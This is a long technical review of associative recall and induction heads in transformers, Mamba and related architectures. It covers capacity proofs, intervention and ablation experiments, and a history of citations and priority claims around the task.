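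### Copying and lookup in pretrained models

The gap also appeared in language models trained on ordinary text. Jelassi and colleagues compared Pythia transformers with Mamba models of similar size, from 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters, all trained on the Pile. Mamba was generally slightly better at predicting text from the Pile, but the smallest Pythia was much better than the largest Mamba at copying passages of web text. Shuffling the words made both worse at copying, but Mamba's performance fell more, and even the largest Mamba never copied a shuffled passage of 300 tokens correctly. Jelassi and colleagues suggest that shuffled text is harder to compress into a fixed-size state.

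They also gave the models a made-up phone book and asked for one person's number. With 70 or more entries, the smallest Pythia beat the largest Mamba. But seventy random ten-digit numbers contain only about 2,300 bits, and even with the names added they would not have come close to filling Mamba's state. The result fits Lindqvist and Orvieto's view that ordinary training does too little to make such models use the space they have.

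The proofs also assume random values, which are the worst case for a fixed state. Most text is more predictable and requires little exact recall, but some practical tasks require a lot. Arora and colleagues trained a transformer and a Mamba model, each with about 1.3 billion parameters, on the same 10 billion tokens. The two had similar perplexities (7.26 and 7.48) and similar average scores on common-sense questions with short inputs (47.6% and 46.8%). The researchers then gave both models passages of 1,920 tokens from US Food and Drug Administration documents, each followed by a label from the passage such as "Type of Test:". The transformer supplied the right entry 73.2% of the time and Mamba 12.9%.

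### Why one attention layer has to be so large

An attention layer keeps every token, so the counting argument doesn't limit it in the same way. But it can still have trouble getting the right token out. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, considered a transformer that must perform induction at every position, using the most recent match. They proved that a single layer with *h* heads, width *m* and *p* bits of precision can do this for sequences of length *n* only if

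*hmp* ≥ constant × *n*

A two-layer transformer needs only a fixed number of heads and a fixed width, but its precision has to grow in proportion to log *n*. *How Transformers Get Rich* (2024) proves that the two layers need only one head each and no feedforward layers.

The proof uses Alice and Bob again. Suppose Alice's bits are 1, 0, 1 and Bob wants the second. Alice's bits go in the even positions of a sequence. Bob puts one question mark just before the bit he wants and another at the end, then fills the other odd positions with zeros. This gives 0 1 ? 0 0 1 ?, and the correct output after the last question mark is 0, the bit that followed the first.

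An attention head outputs a weighted average, so Alice and Bob can each compute the contribution of their own tokens. For each head, Alice sends the average over her tokens and the logarithm of their total weight, and Bob combines them with his part. Her message has *hmp* bits, up to a constant factor. Since Bob can use it to find any of her bits, its length, and therefore *hmp*, must grow in proportion to *n*.

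This works only because each token's key and value depend on just the token and its position, so Alice can compute hers without seeing Bob's tokens. In a second layer, the vector for each of her bits may already contain the preceding token, which the induction circuit uses. Smeared keys and short convolutions also break the assumption. The theorem is therefore consistent with Okpekpe and Orvieto's finding that a one-layer transformer learned recall once it had a convolution.

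The proof doesn't explain why ordinary one-layer transformers fail on short sequences. If a layer has 16 heads that each output 64 numbers of 16 bits, *hmp* is 16,384. Alice's message has at least three times that many bits, so the proof rules out a one-layer solution only for sequences longer than about 98,000 tokens. For shorter ones, the layer could in principle pack the whole sequence into its output and leave the lookup to the final decoding step, which the theorem allows to be any function, though training is unlikely to find such a solution.

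Later work extended these results to harder tasks. Three layers of one head each were known to be enough for an induction head that matches the last *k* tokens, and *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) proves that two layers are enough for any *k*. *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (2024) considers chains of lookups, in which each answer is the next query. In *baebcabebdea*, the final *a* leads to *b*, because *b* followed the previous *a*, and that *b* leads to *c*, because *c* followed the *b* before it. If a standard conjecture about parallel computing holds, the number of layers must grow with the logarithm of the number of lookups.

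### What gated convolutions need

The introduction to *Zoology* cites a theorem in support of the claim that gated convolutions must become wider as sequences get longer if they are to solve MQAR. The theorem itself proves only that a certain size is sufficient. Arora and colleagues defined a simple layer that can stand in for H3, Hyena and similar designs:

**y** = (**uW** + **b**<sub>1</sub>) ⊙ (**h** ∗ **u** + **b**<sub>2</sub>)

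Here **u** is the input, **h** is a filter that depends only on distance, and ∗ means convolution. They proved that such layers can solve MQAR with about *N* log *c* parameters, where *N* is the sequence length and *c* the vocabulary size, if the number of layers grows slowly with *N*. To do so, they turned a parallel search algorithm into a circuit of additions and multiplications, and the circuit into layers. Attention needs about *c*<sup>2</sup> parameters, whatever the sequence length. Experiments suggest that two-layer gated convolutions must be about as wide as the sequence is long.

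The group published a lower bound in 2024, but it concerns depth. The layer multiplies two expressions that are linear in its input, so each layer at most doubles the degree of the polynomial that the network computes, and *L* layers reach at most degree 2<sup>*L*</sup>. To check whether a bit *q* of the query equals a bit *k* of the key, a polynomial can use

*qk* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *k*)

which is 1 if they are equal and 0 if not. With 8,192 tokens in the vocabulary, each token takes 13 bits. Recall multiplies 13 of these factors, each of degree 2, by a bit of the value, for a total degree of 27. No polynomial of lower degree gives the right answer for all inputs. Four layers reach only degree 16, so the network needs at least five.

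Arora and colleagues say this partly explains why H3 and Hyena recalled less than Mamba with states of the same size. But the proof assumes exact answers and a compact binary code for each token. With a wider code of about 180 numbers per token, a related bound requires only two layers. Language models usually have at least a dozen layers, so they easily satisfy both bounds.

Another of their theorems shows that the required depth does grow with sequence length, but only in proportion to log log *N*. With base-2 logarithms, log log *N* rises from 3 at 256 tokens to about 4.3 at a million. This growth is far too slow to explain the large widths that gated convolutions needed in experiments.

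### Adding sparse attention to a fixed state

A hybrid model can avoid the limit on fixed states without comparing every pair of tokens. *Overcoming Long-Context Limitations of State-Space Models via Context-Dependent Sparse Attention* (Zhan, Zhao et al., 2025) studies a harder task called joint recall, in which the value of a key depends on the context. In the sequence `A a 3 b 2 B b 4 a 1`, for instance, the key `a` has the value 3 in context `A` and 1 in context `B`. For *n* combinations of context and key, a fixed-state model again needs at least *n* log<sub>2</sub> *V* bits of state.

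Zhan and colleagues proved that one SSM layer followed by one layer of sparse attention can solve the task with a state dimension proportional to log *n*, in time proportional to *n* log<sup>2</sup> *n*. The attention layer sorts queries and keys into bins by similarity and compares only those in the same bin. If each query can instead attend to only *k* keys at predetermined positions, such as the most recent ones, the state dimension must grow in proportion to *n*/*k*.

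This doesn't contradict the counting argument, because the attention layer still keeps the keys and values of earlier tokens. The hybrid needs less computation than full attention, but its memory still grows with the length of the text.

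## Interventions and ablations in models trained on associative recall

Researchers have replaced activations inside trained models and removed some of their parts to find out how the models perform recall. A model that returns the right value may not have used induction to find it, and the proofs establish only what a network of a given size could do, not what training produces.

### Restoring a corrupted key

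Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025) used interchange interventions in *Mechanistic Evaluation of Transformers and State Space Models* to find where models store the link between a key and its value. (The first author is Aryaman Arora; Simran Arora led *Zoology*.) Suppose a two-layer model reads c 9 k 8 and then the query c, and gives 9 a high probability. Replacing the first c with x removes the link between c and 9, so the probability collapses. The researchers ran the model on the corrupted sequence but, at one position, restored the vector that the second layer had received in the original run. If this vector alone brings back the right answer, it must contain the missing information about c.

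| Position restored | What it means if the answer comes back |
|---|---|
| Key (the first c) | The first layer had not yet moved the information, so the second layer does the whole job |
| Value (the 9) | The first layer had stored c at the position of the 9, as in the induction circuit |
| Query (the final c) | The first layer had already done the whole job |

When one layer does the whole job, Arora and colleagues call it "direct retrieval".

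The researchers trained seven designs on sequences with 32 pairs, a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens and one query at the end. They tried widths from 16 to 256 and learning rates from 0.00003 to 0.03. The table gives the probability of the right answer, in percent, for six of the designs. All columns but the second are for a width of 256.

| Model | Best at any width | Original | Key corrupted | Restored at key | Restored at value | Restored at query |
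|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 100.0 | 100.0 | 4.8 | 5.3 | 100.0 | 4.3 |
| Based | 98.9 | 98.5 | 7.4 | 8.3 | 98.5 | 7.1 |
| Mamba | 90.3 | 90.3 | 4.9 | 5.3 | 5.4 | 90.3 |
| DeltaNet | 85.3 | 84.8 | 1.3 | 1.1 | 0.5 | 84.7 |
| Hyena | 29.9 | 29.9 | 1.5 | 0.9 | 1.6 | 29.9 |
| H3 | 1.8 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 1.0 |

In attention and Based, restoring the vector at the value brings back the whole score, and restoring either of the others does almost nothing. In Mamba, DeltaNet and Hyena, restoring the vector at the query has this effect instead. This is much stronger evidence than a plot of attention weights, because it shows that the model's answer depends on the information at that position. The method is no help for H3, which had almost perfect scores on its designers' smaller test but showed hardly any correct behaviour to restore in this one.

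One Mamba model, with a width of 32, was an exception. Restoring the key raised its probability to 70.9%, close to the original 74.4%, so its second layer did the retrieval.

Results from single-layer models confirm the difference. One-layer Mamba was 96.25% accurate at a width of 256, compared with 91.25% for two-layer Mamba, while attention and Based failed with one layer. Attention also needed positional information. Without it, accuracy at this width fell from 100% to 5.6%, as expected if the first layer has to find the previous token.

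### Association in Mamba's short convolution

"Direct retrieval" identifies the layer that finds the answer, but not what happens inside that layer. Arora and colleagues got a clue from Based, which alternates short convolutions with linear attention. Its convolution copies the key to the value, and its linear attention then retrieves the value. Mamba also has a short convolution, but inside each layer, just before the SSM.

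Mamba's convolution normally spans four tokens. Arora and colleagues shortened it to three, two and one, and also removed it altogether. Mamba learned recall when the convolution spanned at least two tokens, the fewest that give a position access to the previous token. With a one-token convolution, which cannot mix tokens, or with no convolution, its score was close to zero.

They then restored activations inside the layers of the ten Mamba models that had learned the task at least partly. In nine of them, the first layer's convolution had moved information about each key to the *next* key. In the sequence c 9 k 8, where c and k are keys and 9 and 8 are their values, the convolution's output at k can contain c, 9 and k, so the SSM can store the pair c9 when it reaches k. The tenth model had moved the information to the value, as attention does. A convolution that spans two tokens can't reach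 from k back to c, yet Mamba also learned recall with a convolution of that size, so it probably doesn't need to use the next key but tends to learn to.

*On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba* describes the rest of the procedure in a simplified one-layer Mamba trained on MQAR. The convolution covers two tokens and puts the key beside its value. The state then acts as a fast-weight memory updated by simple addition. The trained weights had almost exactly this structure. The state looked like random numbers, but translating it back into tokens showed approximately which value went with which key.

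The simplified Mamba also shares such a memory's weakness with repeated keys. When a key came back with a new value, a one-layer model did no better than guessing among all the values stored for that key. Two-layer models could learn to return the latest value. The study's explanation is that the first layer reads the old value and the second writes the difference, which the delta rule does in a single step.

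### What counts as induction

Arora and colleagues first conclude that Mamba does not use induction, then broaden their definition and conclude that it does. Their data support both conclusions. The narrower definition requires a model to store the key at the value's position in one layer and retrieve the value in another. The broader definition still requires the model to associate key and value in one stage and retrieve the value in a second, but both stages can take place within one layer.

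The broader definition of induction reasonably describes a procedure, but it excludes few models with a fixed-size state. Such a model can't go back to the 9 when the query c arrives, so if it passes the test, it must already have linked c to 9. Nearly every fixed-state model that passes would therefore count as using induction, including the hand-built H3 layer. The real finding is where Mamba makes the link, which could not have been determined from its score.

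The definition excludes at least one mechanism in transformers, which keep every token and can wait until the query arrives to make the link. In pointer arithmetic, which Olsson and colleagues reported in GPT-2, the model finds the earlier c and only then moves forward by one token. Olsson and colleagues define an induction head differently, as an attention head with a certain attention pattern, so Mamba cannot meet their definition.

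### Associative Treecall

In an ordinary recall test, a value always comes right after its key, so a short convolution is ideal for linking them. Language is less regular, and a reader of "John had some chicken" has to connect "John" with "chicken" although the two words are not adjacent. Arora and colleagues designed Associative Treecall to test this kind of link.

A random grammar generates each sequence. Its rules replace a symbol with a short string, and the last token of that string is the "parent" of everything else in it. If one rule produces p X q and another replaces X with r s t, the sequence is p r s t q. The parent of r and s is t, and the parent of p and t is q. The model reads the sequence, sees one of its tokens again, and must return that token's parent. The answer is one position after s, two after r, and four after p. In the main experiment, a rule produced at most five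 symbols, and there were only 20 different tokens.

Mamba did at least as well as every other design at all widths, which is surprising because it had seemed to depend on adjacent pairs. Attention and Based again stored the key at the value, and Mamba again used direct retrieval.

The scores partly reflect memorization, because the grammar makes some parents more likely than others. When the researchers kept a fifth of the possible question-answer pairs out of training, attention with a width of 256 answered 95.6% of familiar pairs correctly and 68.1% of new ones. Mamba also did worse on new pairs but generalized better than most designs, and each model used the same mechanism for familiar and new pairs. The experiment therefore gives no evidence that induction generalizes better than direct retrieval.

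Mamba still learned the task without its convolution, scoring 93.4% at a width of 256, compared with 92.2% for Based. But it switched to the two-layer procedure that attention uses. Restoring the vector at the value's position brought back most of the score, so the first layer's SSM had moved the key to that position and the second layer had retrieved the value.

Mamba can therefore learn two-layer induction, but without a convolution it learned nothing useful about ordinary recall in the same study. Arora and colleagues did not isolate the reason. The recall test had 8,192 tokens instead of 20, and the models went through the training data 16 times instead of 32. A model can also make partial progress on the grammar by starting with likely parents and improving from there, whereas it gains little on random pairs until it links keys to values. The failure on ordinary recall therefore probably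 has more to do with learning than with what the architecture can represent.

### Whether Mamba needs the convolution

Okpekpe and Orvieto got a very different result for ordinary recall. Their one-layer Mamba was 99% accurate on MQAR with its convolution and 98% without it. Removing the gate around the SSM also left accuracy at 98%. They trained for 50 epochs, compared with 16 for Arora and colleagues, and each of their sequences had several queries, which gives a model more to learn from. Either difference might explain why their Mamba didn't need the convolution.

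*On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba* gives only weak support to the opposite view. Accuracy with 16 pairs fell from 100% to 6% without the convolution, but the gate and the decay of the state had already been removed. The state was then a plain sum of terms that each depended on a single token, so the order of the tokens made no difference. The sequences c 9 k 8 and c 8 k 9 leave such a model in the same state, so it can't do better than guess among the 16 values, which gives about 6%. The ablation shows that this stripped-down model needs a convolution, but not that a complete Mamba does, because the complete model's decay makes order matter.

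Boesch and Wee (2026), in *Anatomy of Associative Recall in Fixed-State Recurrences*, tested the convolution in several designs under the same conditions. Their models had one layer, a state of 1,024 numbers and about 29,000 parameters. The convolution covered four tokens and added nothing to the state. With 32 pairs, accuracy averaged over at least ten runs was:

| Model | Without convolution | With convolution |
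|---|---|---|
| Gated DeltaNet | 51.8% | 98.3% |
| RWKV-7 | 65.3% | 99.2% |
| RWKV-7 without its delta-rule term | 39.0% | 95.8% |
| Mamba-2 | 15.1% | 59.2% |

The convolution made a far bigger difference than the way the state is updated. Removing the update rule from RWKV-7, a recurrent model that uses a kind of delta rule, lowered its score by 26 points when it had no convolution, but by only about 3 points when it had one. To check that the models were linking keys to values, Boesch and Wee shuffled the values among the keys. The models then gave the original answer about as often as they would by guessing.

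However, the table uses one learning rate for every model. With a higher rate, Gated DeltaNet reached 87.0% without the convolution and 99.9% with it, so the gap shrank from 47 points to 13. This result largely supports Okpekpe and Orvieto's claim that a poor learning rate can make a component look indispensable. But without its convolution, Mamba-2 never exceeded 17.2% at any learning rate Boesch and Wee tried.

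Even this evidence doesn't settle whether Mamba can learn recall without its convolution, because the version of Mamba-2 tested learned poorly. The official implementation, with the same state size and a tuned learning rate, reached 95.5% with its convolution. The convolution clearly makes recall easier to learn in all these models, but the evidence that Mamba cannot learn recall without it is weaker.

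Small samples misled the researchers on another point. Three runs suggested that decay lowered DeltaNet's accuracy by 32 points, but with 20 runs there was no significant difference. (The paper's discussion still cites the 32 points.)

### A drop in loss without recall

Convolutions have an equally large effect on attention. When Okpekpe and Orvieto added one to a single-layer transformer, accuracy on MQAR rose from 2% to 99%. A convolution on the keys alone was enough, as the earlier experiments with smeared keys suggest. A convolution on the values alone also worked, but one on the queries did not help.

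Without a convolution, the transformer's loss dropped suddenly but its accuracy hardly changed. Okpekpe and Orvieto suggest that training was pushing the model toward induction heads, but that one layer was not enough to make them work.

A simpler explanation is that the transformer learned to answer with values from the current sequence, without learning which value belonged to which key. With 16 pairs, this would lower the loss from about 9 nats, for a guess among all 8,192 tokens, to about 2.8 nats, but accuracy would reach only 6%. The explanation also fits Okpekpe and Orvieto's observation that one-layer transformers recalled about one pair per sequence on average, however many pairs there were, because guessing among the values would get one right on average. Intervening on the keys could test the explanation, but they did not do this.

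The paper describes Mamba's training curve as smooth in one place and as having a "significant loss bump" in another, so its account is poor evidence either way about whether Mamba forms anything like an induction head.

### What a failing score can mean

The most obvious explanation for a low score is that the model ran out of memory. Okpekpe and Orvieto found that recurrent models benefit from width, which enlarges each layer's state, while transformers need a second layer. On the copy task, Mamba with 12 layers and a width of 1,024 scored 0%. When they almost doubled its parameters by increasing the depth to 24 layers, it scored 16%. When they instead kept 12 layers and increased the width to 1,408, which also almost doubled the parameters, it scored 100%.

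Lack of memory doesn't explain this difference well, though. If each unit of width has the same amount of state, the 24-layer model had about 45% more total state than the wide one. *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba* also found, in simplified models trained on recall, that adding layers helped as much as enlarging the state in each layer. Accuracy was about 38% with one layer of state size 12, two of size 6 or three of size 4. The deep, narrow Mamba may have been harder to train. Hybrids can also fail to benefit from some of their layers. Cooper, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Layer Ordering in Hybrid Architectures*, trained eight-layer mixtures of attention and SSM layers on associative recall. Slightly different arrangements had very different scores, and in some, the SSM layers did not improve performance.

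Arora and colleagues attribute the lower scores of SSMs partly to direct retrieval, which needs more memory than induction as the sequence grows. But at a width of 256, their one-layer Mamba did better than their two-layer one, so a lack of memory cannot explain the two-layer model's lower score. DeltaNet's scores are even harder to explain by capacity. It gave the right answer a probability of 85.3% at a width of 64, 55.5% at 128 and 84.8% at 256. The dip at 128 was almost certainly a failure of training, since a wider model has more capacity.

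Okpekpe and Orvieto think decay is part of the problem, because it makes gradients vanish in Mamba. DeltaNet has no such decay, and in their tests it learned MQAR across about as wide a range of learning rates as a transformer did.

If the problem is training, better training should fix it without any change to the architecture. *Mimetic Initialization Helps State Space Models Learn to Recall* reports that Mamba learns copying and recall much more easily when training starts from weights that help an SSM layer imitate attention.

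Boesch and Wee found a more severe failure with only four pairs, placed at the start of a sequence and followed by irrelevant tokens and a query. Three recurrent designs, now with two layers, scored no better than guessing (about 2%) in all 45 runs, with sequences of 64, 128 or 256 tokens. Attention scored 100%. Gradual forgetting would have made the longer sequences harder, but the recurrent models failed equally at every length. A full memory is also an unlikely explanation, because one of these designs had recalled 32 pairs almost perfectly with a single layer.

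Boesch and Wee argue that one answer per sequence teaches the model too little about which tokens to store. They therefore varied the distance between the pairs and the query during training, from zero to the full length, and always tested at the full length. With this curriculum, the same architecture's accuracy rose from 2% to 100% in its best runs. Seven of ten runs exceeded 80%, compared with one of ten when they asked more questions per sequence but kept the distance fixed. These models read the sequence in both directions, so they could process the query before the pairs. A forward-only version, trained with both the curriculum and the extra questions, succeeded in five of ten runs.

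Longer sequences needed a more careful curriculum. At 512 tokens, all six runs failed when the distance grew on a fixed schedule. When it grew only while the model was answering well, all six succeeded, with an average accuracy of 95.4%. The models were tiny and the data artificial, but the result shows that at least some failures at long distances were not caused by a lack of capacity.

A gradual decline in accuracy doesn't reliably show that a model's memory is full either. Without its convolution, Gated DeltaNet fell from 100% with 8 pairs to 97% with 16 and about half with 32, a pattern Boesch and Wee call the signature of a capacity limit. But a better learning rate raised the 32-pair score to 87%, and a convolution that added nothing to the state raised it to 98%. The 32 values contain only about 150 bits, far less than the state's 1,024 numbers can hold.

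Attention can fail for reasons specific to it. On the task with four pairs, it scored 100% when the pairs and the query were always in the same positions. When the distance between them varied in training, all five runs with learned absolute positions failed, because the model did not generalise from one position to another. With rotary embedding, six of ten runs succeeded.

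## Citations, claims of discovery and the charge of rediscovery

Experiments can show how similar two mechanisms are, but to judge whether the people who described the second gave due credit to the first, we have to look at what they claimed and whom they cited. The Anthropic team claimed to have discovered a kind of attention head, and never claimed to have invented the task it performs. But in their main study of these heads, they cited none of the earlier networks trained on that task, and other people made the connection later.

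### What the Anthropic team claimed

Olsson and colleagues write that in their earlier work they "discovered a special kind of attention head". That work, by Elhage and colleagues, credits Chris Olah with discovering induction heads. Olah was also the first to notice the "induction bump", a bump in a model's loss curve when the heads form.

Olsson and colleagues also make two claims of priority about training. They compare the sudden appearance of induction heads with "grokking", in which a network jumps from guessing to perfect generalisation during training. As far as they knew, nobody had previously explained such a phase change by its mechanism, or used circuits inside a model to explain a feature of its overall loss curve. The 2014 paper on the neural Turing machine contradicts neither claim, because Graves and colleagues described the procedure a trained network follows, not how the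 network learned it.

The claim to have discovered the heads is harder to judge because it depends on what counts as the discovery. Nobody could have found such a component in a transformer before 2017, when transformers were introduced, but the rule the heads follow is much older. Olsson and colleagues call it a simple algorithm and never suggest that it was new.

Part of the circuit was familiar too. Olsson and colleagues say it already seemed "widely accepted" that many transformers develop heads that attend to the previous token, and they cite two studies from 2019. Those studies had not described a later head that uses the previous-token head's output to find a match. Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic present this as the main difference between their work and earlier studies of attention heads, which had mostly described where heads attend or matched them to grammatical relations. They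 wanted to explain the whole computation, and they give the example of the previous-token head, whose purpose is impossible to guess from its attention pattern alone.

### The precedents they looked for

Olsson and colleagues looked for precedents and found some in translation and speech recognition. In a translation system that Bahdanau and colleagues described in 2014, attention tends to focus on the word the system is about to translate. In a speech system from 2015, it focuses on the stretch of audio the system is about to transcribe.

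The similarity between attention in translation and an induction head is easy to miss because of how attention is usually plotted. Suppose a system translating "the black cat" into French has written "le chat" and is about to write "noir". It attends to "black". A plot usually labels this step with the word being produced, so the reader sees "noir" next to "black", which looks like a simple match of meanings. But the latest word the system has received as input is "chat", and relative to that word it is attending to what should come next, as an induction head does. Olsson and colleagues add that ordinary copying is a special case of translation, from English into English.

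They call these patterns only "somewhat similar" to induction heads, which seems right, because a translation system doesn't have to find an earlier occurrence of its current word. The 2014 recall task does require this kind of search, so it is a closer precedent than the ones they cited.

### What is missing from the references

Olsson and colleagues cite 51 works, none of them on neural Turing machines, memory networks or fast weights. All but one, a 2010 paper on pre-training, date from 2014 or later. The translation paper by Bahdanau and colleagues appeared in September 2014, a month before *Neural Turing Machines*. So Olsson and colleagues looked for precedents as far back as the year of *Neural Turing Machines*, but in a different branch of research.

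Their review of related work is otherwise fairly broad, covering in-context learning, scaling laws, phase changes, learning dynamics, the tendency of different networks to develop the same features, and attention in translation. It also discusses results that seem to count against their hypothesis, which suggests they weren't avoiding inconvenient papers. In one of these results, LSTMs did better than transformers on artificial data designed to study in-context learning.

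The review by Elhage and colleagues has headings for circuits in vision models, attention heads, the mathematics of transformers and other approaches to interpretability, but none for networks with memory. They do credit Jürgen Schmidhuber's group for a different idea. Each layer in a transformer adds its output to a running sum, a design they trace to the group's LSTMs and highway networks.

The 2022 paper includes comments from two outside researchers, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research and Tom Lieberum of the University of Amsterdam, who had both looked for induction heads in other models. Neither mentions older work on recall. In February 2023, Olah added a summary of follow-up research to the 2021 paper, with a paragraph on induction heads. The paragraph lists replications and a theory that similar heads could learn a linear model from examples in the prompt, but not the associative recall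 tests of H3, published two months earlier.

The list also lacks two other kinds of hand-built copying. In a pointer network, which Vinyals and colleagues introduced in 2015, the attention weights over the input are the output, so each output points to an item in the input. The neural cache, which Grave and colleagues added to language models in 2016, stores each past hidden state **h**<sub>*i*</sub> with the word that came next, *x*<sub>*i*+1</sub>. It then gives a word *w* a probability proportional to Σ<sub>*i*: *x*<sub>*i*+1</sub> = *w*</sub> exp(θ **h**<sub>*i*</sub> · **h**<sub>*t*</sub>), where **h**<sub>*t*</sub> is the current state and θ sets how strongly close matches are weighted. In c 9 k 8 k, it stores the state after the first k with the 8, so if the second k produces a similar state, the 8 becomes more likely. Older caches make every recent word more likely, but this one performs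 something very close to induction, with the offset built in by its designers. Fu and colleagues cite a related design, the pointer sentinel mixture model, but probably only because the same paper introduced a widely used collection of Wikipedia text.

### How the two lines of research met

Fu and colleagues connected the two lines of work in December 2022, less than ten months after Olsson and colleagues published. They cited Ba and colleagues for the associative recall task and Olsson and colleagues for its importance, but their 66 references did not include *Neural Turing Machines*. A year later, in *Zoology*, Arora and colleagues cited all three works and described the task's history.

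| Work | Cites Graves and colleagues, 2014 | Cites Ba and colleagues, 2016 | Cites Olsson and colleagues, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olsson and colleagues, 2022 | No | No | |
| Fu and colleagues, 2022 | No | Yes | Yes |
| *Zoology*, 2023 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| *Mechanistic Evaluation*, 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Zhan and colleagues, 2025 | No | Yes | Yes |

The history in *Zoology* begins with an associative memory that Willshaw and colleagues described in 1969, followed by Hopfield networks in 1982, which retrieve stored patterns by their content, and then the neural Turing machine and fast weights. It ends with the claim that associative recall by attention explains at least part of in-context learning. Arora and colleagues cite both Anthropic papers for this claim. They present the history as one continuous line of research and do not accuse anyone of rediscovery.

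By 2025, "induction" had become a name for the task itself. In *Mechanistic Evaluation of Transformers and State Space Models*, Arora and colleagues note in a footnote that associative recall is also called associative retrieval, associative memory or induction. In the main text, they call induction the task's direct analogue in natural language, and later they use the word for a particular way of solving the task. A reader new to the term could easily conclude that the task and the circuit had always been one subject.

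Zhan and colleagues write that Ba and colleagues "originally introduced" the task in 2016, but Graves and colleagues had already used the name and the basic task in 2014, and Danihelka and colleagues had tested the recall of variables a few months before Ba and colleagues published. The attribution is understandable, since the letter-digit strings of 2016 look much more like current tests than the random bit patterns of 2014. Still, Zhan and colleagues also cite *Zoology*, which could have led them to the older history. In 2026, *Memory by Design* calls the test generator from *Zoology* "canonical", which may lead some later readers to date the task to 2023.

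The claim about in-context learning also changed as researchers repeated it. Olsson and colleagues offered what they called preliminary and indirect evidence that induction *heads* might be the mechanism for most in-context learning in large transformers. Fu and colleagues credit them with arguing that the ability to solve variants of the two *tasks* accounts for most in-context learning. *Zoology* argues that a model's recall ability predicts how well it learns in context. Zhan and colleagues write that Olsson and colleagues "found" a strong correlation between recall ability and in-context learning.

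That last version goes well beyond the original study. Olsson and colleagues found that as the heads formed during training, the in-context learning score rose, but they did not compare language models' scores on a recall task with their in-context learning. The in-context learning score was also nearly the same in all the finished models with at least two layers, so there was little variation for recall scores to correlate with. The later version presented a hypothesis about parts of transformers as an established fact about a benchmark, which probably made the benchmark seem better justified than it was.

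### The general charge of rediscovery

Some critics argue that interpretability researchers motivated by AI safety often overlook earlier work. In *The Engineer's Interpretability Sequence*, a 2023 series of online essays, Stephen Casper argued that this community was too isolated from the rest of machine learning and had reinvented or renamed existing ideas. One of his examples is the study of neurons that respond to several unrelated things, which he connects to older research on disentangling a network's representations.

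*Mechanistic?*, a 2024 paper by Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe, recounts how a "mechanistic" interpretability community grew up alongside an existing one in natural language processing, and how the word came to mark membership of a group as well as a method. Two communities that read different papers will miss some of each other's results.

Both critiques are general and don't draw on the history of induction heads or associative recall. They fit this case only partly, because the Anthropic team cited research on attention heads from natural language processing, and Elhage and colleagues recommended a review of that field. The work they left out came mostly from a separate community of people who design networks with memory.

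### Priority claims about fast weights

Researchers on fast weights make more specific claims. In February 2021, ten months before Anthropic's first paper on induction heads, Schlag and colleagues pointed out that linear transformers are formally equivalent to networks that Schmidhuber had described in the early 1990s. Irie and Gershman credit Schmidhuber's networks of 1991 and 1992 as the first to *learn* how to change their fast weights, and say that Hinton and Plaut had only trained two sets of weights at different speeds. They also say that the later term "hypernetworks" rebranded the idea of training one network to produce the weights of another, and that Mamba is a simplified LSTM of a kind that others had proposed from 2016 onward.

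Schmidhuber's own claims are broader still. According to akmaier's *Five Months in Munich*, he claims that work from 1991 anticipated pre-training, residual networks and generative adversarial networks as well as the transformer. The essay's subtitle, "Revisiting 1991, Without Erasing the Decades That Made It Scale", suggests the usual reply, that an early idea is only part of a later success.

These claims are about how to design and train networks, not about induction heads, which networks develop during training. Irie and Gershman come closest to associative recall, because they describe a fast-weight matrix as an associative memory. But even if Schmidhuber's network was an early transformer layer, that does not give it priority for the induction circuit, in which one layer uses the output of another.

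Irie and Gershman themselves trace memories of this kind back beyond 1991, to work by Kohonen in 1972 and by Steinbuch and Piske in 1963. They add that the algebra relating fast weights to attention is the same as in a 1964 paper on kernel machines. If a shared equation were enough to establish priority, most of the credit for the link between fast weights and attention would belong to work from the 1960s.

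### Replies to the charge

The best defence of the Anthropic team is that they studied something different. Their circuit formed in transformers learning to predict ordinary text, not in a network designed and trained for recall, and it applies the one-step offset at a different point. This is a good answer to the charge that they merely rediscovered an old result, but a weaker explanation for the missing citations. Olsson and colleagues cited translation systems that resemble their circuit more loosely, so a recall task with the same rule would have belonged in the same discussion.

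Elhage and colleagues can also point out that they claimed no novelty for their conceptual points, many of which they said others had already made. They said the same of the mathematics, mentioning a 2021 paper by Dong and colleagues that had derived the same way of splitting a transformer into paths. They described their contribution as using such mathematics to work out what a model is doing. These disclaimers cover the framework but not the induction heads, which the paper explicitly lists as a discovery.

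A missing citation reveals little about what researchers knew or intended. Fu and colleagues, who design networks professionally, used the recall task and also did not cite Graves and colleagues, and neither did Zhan and colleagues. If specialists in the subject omit the same paper, its absence from an interpretability study is weak evidence that safety researchers are unusually insular.

People can even overlook their own work. Irie and Gershman quote Geoffrey Hinton asking in 2022 whether fast weights could mimic a simplified transformer when processing sequences, and answer that Schlag and colleagues had already shown in 2021 that they could. Hinton had also co-authored the 2016 paper by Ba and colleagues, which derived the connection between fast weights and attention for a special case.
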